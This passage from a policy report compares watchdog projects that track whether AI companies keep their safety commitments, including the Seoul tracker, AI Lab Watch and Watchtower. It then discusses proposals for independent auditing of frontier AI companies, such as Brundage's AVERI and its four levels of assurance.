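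The Seoul tracker was easier to score because all sixteen signatories had the same deadline. On 19 February 2025, within about ten days of the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of them had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, which had no framework, xAI, which had a draft full of placeholders, and Meta, which had published a framework but promised some security measures only as far as they were commercially practicable. Even with a shared deadline, somebody has to decide whether a weak framework fulfils the promise.

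METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies but doesn't grade the policies. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, sixteen at first and four later, so at least eight signatories had not published one. This count is less informative than a grade, but a company can hardly dispute it.

AI Lab Watch was a one-person project that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started without funding. He scored seven companies on what he thought they should do, whether or not they had promised it. On sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, with nothing for Meta, Microsoft or DeepSeek. On preparing to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers, no company scored above 5%. These scores may be fair criticism, but a company that never promised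 that level of security has not abandoned a commitment to it.

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he had stopped maintaining the site, though he might return or hand it to someone else. The site therefore doesn't cover any of the changes made in 2026, including Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's record of companies' safety research but has had to add newer work itself.

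Money and legal pressure affect how long such projects last and how much readers can trust them. The Midas Project says it accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although the rule as worded would allow gifts from ordinary employees.

Its founder, Tyler Johnston, also received a subpoena from OpenAI. Landymore reports in Futurism that Johnston said the company wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, such a demand could deter former employees from talking to a watchdog. Those are the people it most needs, because they can describe problems that Watchtower can't detect on a web page, such as a shortage of computing power inside a company.

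### Comparing the trackers

| Project | Coverage | Speed | Likely cause of a false alarm | Still maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' study | 16 companies, eight promises | More than six months after the evidence closed | Silence counts as failure | No, it was a single round |
| AI Safety Index | Nine companies, safety practice in general | Months | Low grades for things a company never promised | Yes |
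| Watchtower | Safety policies and releases of the major AI companies | Days, in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex | A strict reading of an ambiguous clause | Yes, in 2026 |
| Seoul tracker | Sixteen companies, one deadline | About ten days | Partial and complete failures grouped together | Unclear |
| AI Lab Watch | Seven companies, safety practice in general | Irregular | Low scores for things a company never promised | No, since September 2025 |

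All of these projects depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they too can give companies a reason to publish less. Scoring silence as failure has its faults, but it is the only method here that penalizes a company for saying nothing.

Testing the models directly would reduce this dependence. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that repeatedly tests what models refuse to write about, using more than 400 social issues. It detected unannounced changes in company policy when applied to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Those policies covered content moderation rather than catastrophic risk, but a similar system could check a promise such as xAI's old limit on answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It could not test a model that a company uses only internally.

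High scores have been a poor guide to which companies would keep their promises. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause had all been among the top six in Wang and colleagues' study, with scores between 67% and 83%. This is partly because a company can weaken only a pledge it has made, and the companies that score well for publishing safety documents are mostly those with the most commitments. Apple, Adobe and Palantir scored far lower, but none of them was among the original Seoul signatories.

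### What an auditor could see

Some researchers want to replace this scoring from outside with independent audits. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its premise, according to Fortune (2026), is that AI companies should not evaluate themselves. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing effective and universal.

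*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor who would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own stated policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would need access to material that no tracker has, including training processes, governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power.

That access would help establish the dates that outsiders could not. Allocation records would show how much computing power OpenAI gave to research on controlling very capable AI. Board papers and interviews might show when a company's leaders decided to depart from a commitment. Test logs would show whether Google evaluated the upgraded Deep Think before releasing it.

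Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend this level for advanced AI in general, and they recommend that the leading companies soon move to the second level, where auditors see more private information and examine the whole organisation. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now a company that tries to hide a decision might succeed.

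Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They propose that findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, and that a major release or serious incident should trigger a new review. Both changes would help date a breach, because an auditor who visits once a year might be able to say only that it happened sometime in the past twelve months.

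Looking at the whole organisation also helps outsiders check promises about how a company uses its models internally. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards for use inside OpenAI, which nobody could check by testing the released product. The Future of Life Institute reports that some external testing for OpenAI finished only after a period of wide use inside the company. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of the Californian and New York laws and the case for auditing companies as well as individual models.

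Under the proposal, boards, executives and sometimes regulators could receive an auditor's full report while everyone else got a summary or a redacted version. Similarly, METR saw evidence it could not publish when it worked on Anthropic's research threshold. An audit could therefore give a company's directors a much earlier notice date without changing the disclosure date. To prevent that, the contract would have to let the auditor announce that the company had broken a commitment, even if the supporting evidence stayed confidential.

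Companies would normally hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for American accounting firms. AVERI has a smaller version of the same problem. It raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, partly from employees of AI companies who, Brundage says, "know where the bodies are buried". Some of these donors presumably own shares in the companies concerned, though they may well want more accountability.

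Without a legal requirement, pressure to accept audits would have to come from elsewhere. The Decoder mentions insurers and business customers, who could refuse to deal with unaudited companies. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems.

Gallagher doubts that auditing would be enough. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. An audit of compliance alone would also have found little wrong with Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, since the company followed its own rules for amendments. An auditor could partly address this by examining each revision and reporting whether the company was meeting the old wording when it made the change. Such a report would have settled the argument over Anthropic's edit to its security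 standard in May 2025.
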